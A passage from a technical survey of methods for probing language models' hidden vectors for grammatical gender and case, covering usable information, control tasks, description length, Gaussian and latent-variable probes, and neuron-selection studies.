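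Kann trained word vectors on several versions of each Wikipedia corpus. Word vectors, which predate BERT, give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. She left the text unchanged in one version and reduced every word to its dictionary form in another, so that *la llave bonita* ("the pretty key") became *el llave bonito*, with a masculine article and adjective although *llave* is feminine. She then trained classifiers to predict whether a noun was masculine or feminine and tested them on common nouns for inanimate things.

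The classifiers beat always guessing the more common gender by up to 30 percentage points when agreement was left in, but never beat it significantly when the surrounding words were in dictionary form. Kann also looked for a single direction in the vectors that separated the genders. For Spanish, the correlation between a noun's position along this direction and its gender was 0.85 with agreement and 0.07 without.

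Results for Swedish are similar. Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat predicted the gender of Swedish nouns from vectors based on a single neighbouring word. Their classifier was right for 92% of the nouns when it used the preceding word, which is often an article or adjective. With the following word, it scored 71% during development, no better than always guessing the more common gender. Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, likewise found that accuracy fell sharply once they removed articles and similar clues from the training text.

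Persian text has no gendered articles or adjectives, so a model trained on Persian lacks the clues that made gender easy to find in these studies.

### Gender and meaning in 18 languages

Williams, Blasi and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems*, tested more directly whether the gender of inanimate nouns has nothing to do with meaning, as Kann's result might suggest. They needed a description of each noun's meaning that could not contain its gender. Spanish word vectors can reveal gender, because feminine nouns tend to follow *la* and masculine nouns *el*, so they used vectors from English, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Turkish, none of which has gender on inanimate nouns. For Spanish *casa* ("house", feminine), for example, they used the vector of English *house*.

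They paired these five languages with 18 that have gender, which gave 90 pairs. Seventeen of the 18 were Indo-European, and the other was Hebrew. For each pair they collected inanimate nouns from multilingual dictionaries and set a quarter of them aside for testing.

Each vector had 50 numbers. The method, canonical correlation analysis, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get one score per noun. It also assigns each gender a value, and chooses the weights and values that make the scores correlate as strongly as possible with the genders of the training nouns. For Spanish and English, the weights should give English vectors high scores for nouns that are feminine in Spanish, such as *house*, and low scores for nouns that are masculine, such as *paper* (*papel*). With 50 weights to adjust, the method could find some correlation even in meaningless data, so Williams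 and colleagues measured the correlation on the nouns they had set aside.

They used a permutation test to judge whether a correlation could be due to chance. For each pair, they shuffled the genders of the training nouns at random 100,000 times, rerunning the whole analysis and recording the correlation after each shuffle. If meaning and gender were unrelated, the true genders should produce no stronger a correlation than shuffled ones. Because they were testing 90 pairs, they multiplied each p-value by 90 and required the result to be below 0.05. A pair could therefore pass only if at most 54 of the 100,000 shuffles produced a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

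Of the 90 pairs, 55 gave a significant result. Japanese vectors did so for 13 of the 18 languages, English and Mandarin for 12 each, and Korean and Turkish for 9 each. The abstract reports a correlation for all 18 languages, but the detailed results show none for Slovak, Croatian or Ukrainian, and show one for Slovenian only with Mandarin vectors.

Williams and colleagues suspect that these failures are due to small samples, which is plausible for Slovak. Its pairing with Turkish had only 218 nouns, leaving about 164 to fit 50 weights and 54 to test them. By a standard approximation, a correlation measured on 54 nouns would have to exceed about 0.43 to pass. French and English shared 6,257 nouns, so a correlation of about 0.08 would have been enough. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because Ukrainian never passed with between 909 and 1,380 nouns per pairing, while Romanian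 had fewer than 500 and isn't among the failures.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to read too much into the 55 successes, since a significant correlation in a large sample may be very weak. The English vectors may also contain some information about form, because the software builds them partly from five-character pieces of words. For example, French nouns in *-tion* are nearly all feminine and often have English counterparts with the same ending. Shared endings can hardly explain the Japanese results, though, and Japanese had the most successes.

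Kann's failure is compatible with these correlations. Suppose 60% of a language's nouns are masculine, and nouns for containers are feminine 48% of the time instead of 40%. Meaning is then correlated with gender, but "masculine" is still the best guess for a container, so a classifier that uses meaning is no more accurate than one that always guesses masculine. Kann's test could easily miss a correlation this small.

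Some of the link may also be an accident of history. Williams and colleagues found that the weights for French resembled those for Spanish and Italian more than those for Polish, as one would expect if related languages had inherited the genders of many nouns. In *Cross-lingual Embeddings Reveal Universal and Lineage-Specific Patterns in Grammatical Gender Assignment*, Veeman, Berdicevskis and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on one language's nouns and tested them on another's. Within the Indo-European family, accuracy fell by about five percentage points for every thousand years since the two languages split. Yet classifiers trained on Arabic or Hebrew, which are outside that family, did better than chance on the inanimate nouns of Slavic languages in 8 of 10 pairings. The word vectors combined meaning with spelling, so it isn't clear which carried over.

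Gender can also appear to affect word choice when the effect comes from meaning. In *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, Williams, Cotterell and colleagues (2020) found in six languages that an inanimate noun's gender was related to the adjectives and verbs used with it. In *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023) checked whether this held among nouns of similar meaning. In five languages, knowing a noun's gender reduced the uncertainty about its adjective by 0.24 to 0.55 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Once they controlled for the noun's meaning, the reduction was less than 0.001 bits.

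### Meaning without the grammatical feature

A model can represent a meaning that correlates with a grammatical feature without representing the feature itself. For example, a test set might contain 100 French nouns, half masculine and half feminine, of which 20 refer to men or women. If a probe of a Persian model's hidden vectors can detect only whether a noun refers to a man or a woman, it will classify the gender of those 20 correctly and of about half of the other 80, for an accuracy of about 60%. This is better than chance, but only because the probe can detect the sex of the people the 20 nouns refer to.

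Leaving out nouns for people removes this problem but not the weaker correlations that Williams and colleagues found. A stricter test uses nouns whose gender differs between languages. Kann's list of common objects includes 17 whose names have opposite genders in Spanish and German. "Apple" is feminine in Spanish (*manzana*) and masculine in German (*Apfel*), while "fork" is the reverse (*tenedor*, *Gabel*). A probe that relied only on meaning would give the same answer for both words in a pair, getting one right and one wrong, so it would score exactly 50% over the 17 pairs. A higher score would have to come from the words themselves, such as their spelling, or from German or Spanish text in the training data.

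A related problem arises in models of languages that do have grammatical gender, where information about sex and grammatical gender is mixed together. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) describes a method that estimates a separate direction for each in the vectors, then removes the grammatical part from the direction for sex. Persian has no grammatical gender, so a model trained only on Persian should have a direction for sex and none for grammatical gender.

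Case is also partly arbitrary. Persian readers work out who did what to whom, much as Mandarin readers work out number, so a Persian model may well represent subjects and objects. But German also requires the dative after *mit* ("with") and the accusative after *ohne* ("without"), and the prepositions' meanings don't explain the difference. A researcher could train a probe to separate accusative from dative using only the objects of verbs, then test it on nouns that follow prepositions, with the articles hidden. If the probe relied on roles the model learned from Persian, it should do well on new objects of verbs and no better than chance after *mit* and *ohne*.

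## Measuring how much of a grammatical feature can be recovered

A probe's score for German gender depends on what the model learned, but also on how common each label is, the type of probe and the amount of labelled German used to train it.

### How a probe works

In *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Schröter and Basirat (2025) trained probes for gender in seven languages, including German, Arabic and Italian. They ran sentences from Universal Dependencies treebanks through multilingual BERT and recorded each noun's vector at every layer. For each language and layer, they trained a probe on 80% of the nouns, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested the probe on the remaining 10%.

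Each probe is a logistic regression. The German probe has 768 weights and a constant for each of the three genders. To score a gender, it multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching weight, adds up the results, and adds the constant. It converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for masculine, feminine and neuter become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If the noun is masculine, the loss is −log₂ 0.665, or about 0.59 bits. Training adjusts the weights and constants to lower the average loss.

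The loss depends on both how often the probe is right and how confident it is. Suppose a language has two equally common genders, and a probe is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Each mistake adds almost 10 bits to the total loss, so the average loss is 1.00 bits per noun, the same as if the probe had given each gender a probability of 50%. A probe that always gave the correct gender a probability of 66% would always be right, but its average loss would still be 0.6 bits per noun.

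### Usable information

Without a noun's vector, a probe does best by giving each gender its overall frequency as a probability. Its average loss is then the entropy of the labels. Schröter and Basirat's German nouns were 37% masculine, 41% feminine and 22% neuter, which gives an entropy of 1.54 bits. Their Arabic nouns were 67% masculine and 33% feminine, which gives 0.91 bits.

Usable information is the amount by which the vector lowers this loss. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it as

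I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here Y is the label, X is the hidden vector and V is a fixed family of probes, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach without the vector, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. The family has to include probes that ignore the vector, as a logistic regression does when its weights are zero. Access to the vector therefore never raises the lowest loss, so usable information is never negative.

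Mutual information, the standard measure from information theory, puts no limit on the probe. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. In principle, an encrypted message contains everything the original does, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message creates usable information without increasing mutual information.

Hidden vectors can have the same problem. Imagine that nouns are feminine when exactly one of two numbers in the vector is positive, and masculine when both or neither are. If all four combinations are equally common, a logistic regression can do no better than guessing, so the information usable to that probe is 0 bits. A probe with one extra layer can combine the two numbers and recover the full 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point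 that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of total information but little usable information. A report of usable information should therefore always name the type of probe.

Researchers can't compute the lowest possible loss exactly, so they train a probe and use its loss on the test words as an estimate. Xu and colleagues show that the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. The estimated score can also be negative, for example when an overconfident probe has a higher loss than predicting from the label frequencies alone. Schröter and Basirat set negative values to zero in their main results. This keeps the score consistent with its definition, but it hides the difference between a probe that learned something misleading and one that learned nothing.

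### Dividing by the entropy of the labels

A gain of 0.8 bits would remove nearly all the uncertainty about gender in Arabic but about half of it in German. Basirat and colleagues therefore divide usable information by the entropy of the labels, which gives the share of the uncertainty that the probe removes, from 0 to 1.

With two equally common genders, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probe's loss is 0.6 bits, the usable information is 0.4 bits and the normalised score is also 0.4. A probe would get this score if it were right about 85% of the time and gave each answer a probability of 85%.

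The score is harder to interpret when most words lack the feature. Suppose 2% of the tokens in an English text are nominative pronouns such as *he*, 2% are accusative pronouns such as *him*, and the other 96% are labelled "no case". The entropy is only 0.28 bits, because the label is nearly always "no case". A probe that only recognises *he* and *him* might leave 0.02 bits of uncertainty, which would give a score of (0.28 − 0.02) / 0.28, or 0.93.

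Even a probe that couldn't tell *he* from *him* would do well, because it would be unsure only about the 4% of tokens that are pronouns. It would lose 1 bit on each of those, or 0.04 bits per token overall. The last column below excludes the tokens without case, assuming that all the remaining loss comes from the pronouns.

| What the probe can tell | Loss per token | Score, all tokens | Score, pronouns only |
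|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Which tokens have case | 0.04 bits | 0.86 | 0 |
| Also *he* from *him*, with some doubt | 0.02 bits | 0.93 | 0.50 |

A probe can therefore score 0.86 without being able to distinguish nominative from accusative. In German, a probe has to distinguish the cases on a large share of the tokens to get a similar score.

The score is undefined for a language that lacks the feature. No Turkish word has a gender label, so a researcher who leaves out unlabelled tokens has no tokens left to test. If the researcher instead labels every token "none", the entropy and the probe's loss are both 0, so the score is 0 divided by 0.

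Pooling several languages avoids the division by zero but changes what the score measures. Suppose half the tokens are Turkish, all labelled "none", and half are French, of which half are "none", a quarter masculine and a quarter feminine. The pooled entropy is 1.06 bits. A probe that can only distinguish Turkish from French has a loss of 0 bits per token on Turkish and 1.5 on French, or 0.75 on average. Its pooled score is 0.29, although it can't distinguish masculine from feminine. Scoring each language separately against the pooled entropy gives Turkish a perfect 1 and French −0.41, which becomes 0 if negative values are set to zero. A calculation like this could explain the high gender scores that Basirat and colleagues report for Turkish and Japanese.

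### Grammar from the probe's own training data

Even a well-defined score may not show that the model represents the grammar, because the probe itself learns from labelled text in the foreign language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether a successful probe shows that the vectors encode grammar or has "just learned the task". *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it receives the vector for *walk*. Such a probe needs the vector only to identify the word.

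In the same way, a probe on ParsBERT could learn from a German treebank that *Tisch* ("table") is masculine. ParsBERT would only have to give *Tisch* a different vector from other words, which it could do without having learned any grammar. The probe would learn the gender from the treebank's labels.

A small network can learn a lot from labelled text alone. Acs and colleagues compared their probes with a network that read each sentence character by character and learned only from the 2,000 labelled sentences available for each task. Its accuracy averaged 85.0% over the 247 tasks. Probes on multilingual BERT averaged 90.4%, and probes on XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, averaged 91.8%. The pretrained models had a larger advantage for case and gender in nouns, at 8 to 13 percentage points. But for gender in verbs, the network without pretraining reached 87.8%, while the probes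 on the two pretrained models reached 88.0% and 88.5%. An accuracy of 88% on that task is therefore hardly evidence that a model had learned gender beforehand.

### Unseen words

One remedy is to test the probe on words that weren't in its training data, because a probe that has never seen *Tisch* with a label can't have memorised the word's gender. Acs and colleagues made sure that no target word appeared in both the training and test sets.

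The probe could still learn rules of spelling. German nouns ending in *-heit* are feminine, so a probe trained on *Freiheit* ("freedom") could classify *Krankheit* ("illness") correctly if the two words' vectors share something that reflects the ending. Holding out words also doesn't work for words that have only a few forms, such as the German definite article, because a probe trained without *dem* can't be expected to classify it as dative.

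Schröter and Basirat probed multilingual BERT for gender in Beja, a Cushitic language of north-east Africa that was absent from the model's training data. The probe recovered a moderate amount of information about gender, which they suspect comes from related languages such as Arabic. But the probe was trained on several hundred labelled Beja nouns, and Beja marks gender mainly with prefixes and suffixes on the noun, so the probe may have learned those markers by itself.

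### Untrained controls

Running the same probe on an untrained control would help settle the Beja question. The control has the same layers as the model and receives the same tokens, but its weights are random. Random weights still turn different words into different vectors and mix in information from neighbouring words. If the probe does as well on the control as on the model, the input and the design of the network are enough to explain the probe's success.

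Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe to predict parts of speech from each of the two layers of ELMo, a 2018 English model, and from an untrained network with random weights. The probe was right 97.2% of the time on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on the untrained network. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's training made almost no difference.

Their untrained network still started from ELMo's trained word vectors. In a study of a Persian model, the token vectors should be random too, or the control will include part of what the model learned from Persian. Acs and colleagues compared trained BERT models with randomly initialised ones and found that probes worked much better on the trained models.

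A difference between the trained model and the control shows that training helped, but not why. Training on Persian might make German case easier to recover because the model learned about subjects and objects, or because it learned something more general, such as which nearby words to combine. If the Persian corpus contained some German, the model may also have learned German from it.

### Random labels

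Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task, which tests how well a probe can memorise. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. If *dog* gets the label "adverb", every *dog* in the text has that label. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

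| Vectors and probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, linear probe | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo first layer, linear probe | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo second layer, linear probe | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo first layer, probe with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points better than the linear one on parts of speech but more than 20 points better at memorising random labels, so its success on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes on ELMo's second layer do about as well on parts of speech as probes on the untrained network, but they are much worse at memorising words. Hewitt and Liang conclude that they must rely more on something ELMo learned.

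The larger probe also often mislabelled singular names ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it separately detected the ending and the fact that the word was a name, then combined the two to classify the word as a plural name, a classification that ELMo hadn't made.

Selectivity has become a standard measure, but for a foreign language, high selectivity does not necessarily mean that the model encodes the property. A probe that learned that *-heit* is feminine would do well on real German genders and badly on random ones, since random labels don't follow endings. Its selectivity would be high even if the model had learned nothing about gender. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI models, therefore overstates what selectivity shows in this case when it says that high selectivity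 indicates that a model's activity genuinely encodes the property.

A better control task matches the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden vector from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. One control gives every position its own random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, and all 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on these shuffled ones. For German gender, the equivalent control would shuffle the genders among nouns with the same ending. A probe that relied only on endings would do no better on the real genders than on the shuffled ones.

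Researchers also dispute what the random labels measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate classifier. It reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests in the same study suggested otherwise. The study questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. The objection is fair because a model that keeps track of which word it received provides the information the control task requires.

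### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its score. They imagine that Alice has the hidden vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, she can use it to shorten the message.

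In the version that is easiest to run, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Neither of them has a trained probe at the start, so for two genders the first block costs 1 bit per noun. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

t₁ log₂ K + the sum of the probe's losses on each later block

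where t₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels.

Suppose we send the gender labels of 1,000 nouns in blocks of 100, 300 and 600, and each noun has one of two genders. The first block takes 100 bits, or one bit per noun. If the probe's average loss is 0.8 bits per noun on the second block and 0.5 on the third, the total is 100 + 240 + 300 = 640 bits. A probe trained on a different set of vectors that reached a loss of 0.5 after the first 100 nouns would need 550 bits. Both probes end with the same loss, but the second set of vectors makes gender easier to learn.

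Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe. On ELMo's word vectors before any context is added, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. This code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In a second experiment on parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with ELMo's first layer and 95.7% with the untrained version, but the code length was about 53% longer for the untrained version (294 kilobits against 192). Code length was also less sensitive to the researcher's choices. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for random labels than for real ones in eight, but code length was never shorter for the random labels.

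Measuring description length makes it harder to mistake a large probe with plenty of labelled data for a model that represents grammar. But spelling rules such as the one for *-heit* are also simple, and a probe can learn them from a few examples. A short description length is therefore evidence about a Persian model only if the description length for an untrained control is longer.

### The argument over what a successful probe shows

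Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if a probe can predict gender from a model's vectors, the vectors contain information about gender, however the probe learned to extract it. They therefore reject the distinction between a model that encodes grammar and a probe that has learned the task. A probe's loss can only overstate how much uncertainty about gender remains once the vectors are known, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. They recommend using the most accurate probe that researchers can train, however large.

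They also object to control tasks for treating memorisation as a fault, since speakers memorise a lot of their language, including the gender of many nouns. A control task is also artificially simple, because it always gives a word the same label, while in real language a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb.

But as they point out, their argument implies that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, provided that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector. The sentence could then, in principle, be reconstructed from its vectors. The same is true of any network that keeps sentences distinct, including one with random weights. A Persian model's vectors for a German sentence would therefore contain everything the sentence reveals about case, but so would an untrained model's, so mutual information can't show what a model has learned.

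Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText word vectors, which ignore context, in 11 languages. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of them, and never by more than 9% of the total uncertainty. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText only 0.23. Perfect probes would never leave more uncertainty with BERT than with fastText, because BERT's vectors also contain the identity of the word, but these probes had too little data to extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, though they didn't offer a way to measure this.

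In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) write that the earlier argument, that processing a sentence cannot add information, holds only with unlimited labelled data, and that nobody would need a pretrained model in that case. They instead measure how much information a probe can extract after a given number of labelled examples. On this measure, processing a sentence can add information, as training a model is supposed to do. With very few examples, however, BERT's long vectors led the probe to fit accidental patterns, and it did worse than if it had ignored the vectors.

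Pimentel and colleagues are right that a probe extracts real information, but a successful German probe may be extracting information that was already in the German sentence. To claim that a model learned something relevant from Persian, a researcher has to show that training on Persian made German case or gender easier to extract.

### Comparing with a German model

An untrained control gives a lower reference point for a probe's score, and a model of the same design trained on German gives an upper one. Suppose a probe for German case scores 0.35 on the untrained control, 0.40 on the Persian model and 0.80 on the German model. Training on Persian then raises the score by 0.05, one ninth of the 0.45 gained by training on German. Reported alone, the 0.40 would exaggerate how much training on Persian helps. Training the probe on each model with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled German words would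 also show whether the Persian model's advantage over the control disappears as the probe gets more data.

The upper reference matters because some tasks are hard even for models trained on the language. In Acs and colleagues' tests, probes for case in German nouns reached 72.9% on multilingual BERT and 80.7% on XLM-RoBERTa, both trained on German text. For names, the probes reached 66.6% and 68.8%, while the character network without pretraining reached 64.6%. A Persian model that did badly on German names would not be doing much worse than models trained on German.

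Subtracting one score from another can hide information that only one of the models provides. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by training one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden vector. The drop in loss from the first probe to the second measures what the vector adds. The baseline is often the word's identity, but it could be the untrained control's vector for the same word. The drop would then measure what Persian training made available beyond what random weights provide.

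Well-chosen test sentences can also help show what a probe relies on. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) studied probes that predict which words in a sentence are grammatically linked, using BERT and two larger models. The probes predicted these links far better than the raw distances between hidden vectors did, but they also tended to link words that were close together. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points at a distance of only three words. This weakness is much harder to see in ordinary text, where linked words are often neighbours.

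Some German sentences would separate spelling from grammatical role in a similar way. In *die Frau sieht das Kind* ("the woman sees the child"), neither the articles nor the nouns show which is the subject. A researcher could train a probe on sentences with *der* and *den*, then test it on sentences like this one. Even an untrained network has information about word order, so a probe on it might do better than chance. If a probe on the Persian model did clearly better than that, the forms of the articles couldn't explain the difference, though German text in the model's training corpus could.

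## Measuring how many neurons carry a grammatical feature

A normalised score of 0.80 for German gender could come from five neurons or from several hundred. In this section, a neuron is one element of a hidden vector unless noted otherwise. A researcher who finds that five are enough can examine them one at a time, or change them without changing the rest of the vector.

### Information against number of neurons

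A researcher can give the probe only the *k* most informative neurons and measure the usable information. Repeating this for every *k* from 1 to 768 gives a curve. The table has invented values for two models.

| Neurons kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 768 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Model A has a compact encoding of gender, meaning that a few neurons predict it about as well as all 768. Model B has a distributed encoding, meaning that prediction takes many neurons, each only weakly informative. There is no agreed boundary between the two, so a study should report how many neurons it takes to reach some share of the full score. Here, 90% of the full score is 0.72, which takes ten neurons or fewer in model A and more than 300 in model B.

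The score from all 768 neurons also matters. If it is 0.03, it makes little difference whether four of them would score as well.

A count of selective neurons can't replace this curve. Basirat and colleagues used such counts, based on LAPE scores, to judge how localised case and gender are in ParsBERT. They warn that a small count doesn't mean the model lacks the information.

### Choosing the neurons

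To draw the curve, a researcher has to find the best set of neurons of each size. There are 294,528 ways to choose two neurons out of 768 and about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten, so nobody can try them all. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) developed a practical way to search in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. They use "intrinsic probing" to mean studying how a vector encodes a property as well as whether it does.

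The obvious shortcut is a greedy search. The researcher trains 768 probes, each on a single neuron, and keeps the best neuron. The researcher then trains 767 probes, each on that neuron plus one other, and keeps the best pair. Each step has one fewer candidate than the last, so selecting 50 neurons takes 37,175 probes for one grammatical feature in one language at one layer.

A greedy search picks neurons one at a time, so it can also miss two that are informative only in combination.

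### One Gaussian for each value

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues kept the greedy search but replaced the thousands of probes with a single one. Their probe describes the vectors of all plural words with a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and the vectors of singular words with another. Each Gaussian consists of an average for every neuron and a covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. The probe then applies Bayes' rule to a new word:

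p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σ p(h | v′) p(v′)

Here h is the word's vector, v is a value such as "plural", and the sum runs over all the values.

Suppose singular and plural are equally common, and one neuron averages 0 for singular words and 2 for plural words, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the neuron's activity for a new word is 1.5, the plural curve is 2.72 times as high as the singular curve at that point, so the probability of plural is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. A second neuron with the same averages and the same activity, varying independently of the first, would raise the probability to 88%. If the second neuron were almost a copy of the first, the covariance matrix would reflect that and the probability would stay close to 73%.

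To score only neurons 5, 90 and 411, the researcher takes their three averages and the nine covariance matrix entries among them. These define exactly the Gaussian for those three neurons, so one fit is enough to score any subset. Logistic regression doesn't allow this because it might split a large weight between two neurons that behave almost identically. If the researcher then left one out, the weight on the other would be too small.

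The disadvantage is that the probe requires many quantities to be estimated. A covariance matrix for 768 neurons contains 295,296 different numbers, and the probe needs one matrix for each value of the grammatical feature. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore added a Bayesian prior, which keeps the estimates usable when there are fewer words than neurons.

### Results for 36 languages

They applied the probe to Universal Dependencies treebanks in 36 languages, using vectors from the final layer of multilingual BERT and, for comparison, fastText word vectors. They fitted the Gaussians on one part of each treebank, chose up to 50 neurons on a second part and measured the result on a third.

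On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons (5%) held most of the detectable information about a grammatical feature, and further neurons added little. For fastText, about 10 of 300 (3%) were enough, so the two models differ less in the share of neurons needed than in the number. With only two neurons, fastText's average score was 0.306, around twice BERT's, but by 50 neurons the gap had shrunk to 0.053.

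English tense was one of the most compact cases, since two BERT neurons were enough to separate most past-tense verbs from most present-tense ones. The Indic languages were an exception to the general pattern, because BERT's two best neurons held more information than fastText's.

For Latin, accuracy alone could wrongly suggest that a handful of neurons encode the grammar well. For both kinds of vector, the probe got slightly over 65% of words right, averaged over the grammatical features, but always guessing the most common value would also have got 65%. The normalised information was about zero, so the probe had found almost nothing, and the encoding was neither compact nor distributed.

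The figure of 35 is approximate. It marks where the average curve becomes nearly flat, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues followed the curve only to 50 neurons. They found that the full vector gave little or no more accuracy than 50 neurons, but they could not make the same comparison for information because the probe's estimates get worse as it receives more neurons.

### Where the Gaussian probe fails

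Adding a neuron to a set can lower the estimate of the set's information, even though it can never lower the information itself. Many neurons' values don't follow a Gaussian (a bell curve), and the probe then assigns very high probabilities to wrong answers. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues saw their estimates for case fall after a certain number of neurons, so they reported the best score that any selected subset had reached so far. They also found two fastText neurons that together were informative about Portuguese number, but that the search had missed because their values didn't fit a Gaussian.

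In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) tried to build a probe that assumes no particular distribution and needs only one round of training. An existing method trained a linear probe on all 768 neurons and then set the unwanted ones to zero, but that probe was never trained on incomplete vectors.

Their solution was to train the probe on incomplete vectors from the start. At each step, the program draws five random subsets of neurons, sets the others to zero, and adjusts the probe's weights to predict the labels from what remains. In one version it first draws the size of the subset and then the neurons, so small subsets come up as often as large ones. The subset is a latent variable, meaning that it is unobserved, so the model averages over it. An exact average would cover 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, so the program uses samples.

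They compared the methods on 29 combinations of language and grammatical feature in multilingual BERT, using neurons drawn at random. The table gives average normalised scores. Its last column shows the version that draws the size first.

| Neurons | Gaussian probe | Linear probe trained on all neurons | Linear probe trained on random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| 50 | −1.20 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
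| 100 | −3.97 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| 250 | −61.70 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 768 | −1,067 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The Gaussian probe was often more accurate than the new probe, but its scores look absurd because it was so overconfident when it was wrong. On small sets of neurons chosen by greedy search, the two probes did about equally well, so the 2020 results for the first few neurons aren't in much doubt.

The new probe scores lower than probes trained separately on each subset, because one set of weights has to serve every subset. Stańczak and colleagues trained both kinds for six of the combinations. With 50 random neurons, the separate probes scored 0.36 and the shared one 0.21. With all 768, the scores were 0.81 and 0.74. The shared probe therefore reaches 28% of its full score with 50 neurons, while the separate probes reach 44%. As a result, the feature looks spread across more neurons when the same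 vectors are tested with the shared probe, which takes less compute.

Stańczak and colleagues also drew the curve for gender. It was higher and rose faster for Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders, than for Russian and Polish, which have three. They conclude that information about gender is more dispersed in Russian and Polish. But a linear probe needs one direction to separate two genders and usually two to separate three, so some of the difference may come from the number of genders rather than from how BERT handles these languages. A researcher could check this by drawing the Russian curve for masculine and feminine nouns only.

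### Good probes and good rankings

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out that these studies use the same probe to choose the neurons and to test them. A high score may mean that the method chose good neurons, or that the probe is good at using whatever neurons it gets.

To separate the two, they combined three ways of ranking neurons with two kinds of probe. One ranking uses the size of the weights in a linear probe, and another uses the greedy search with the Gaussian probe. The third, Probeless, uses no probe. It averages the vectors for each value of the feature and ranks neurons by how much the averages differ. They also tried random rankings and each ranking in reverse, so that the probe received the lowest-ranked neurons first.

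They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT. In almost half, as expected, best-first rankings did better than random ones, and random ones did better than reversed ones. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes one probe, whether Gaussian or linear, did better with neurons from a random or reversed ranking than the other did with the neurons it ranked highest.

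Testing the different rankings with the same probe gives a fairer comparison. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian method's ranking than its own, but with large sets its own ranking was better. The Gaussian probe was also less selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense, so part of its high accuracy probably came from memorising words.

### Neurons the model uses

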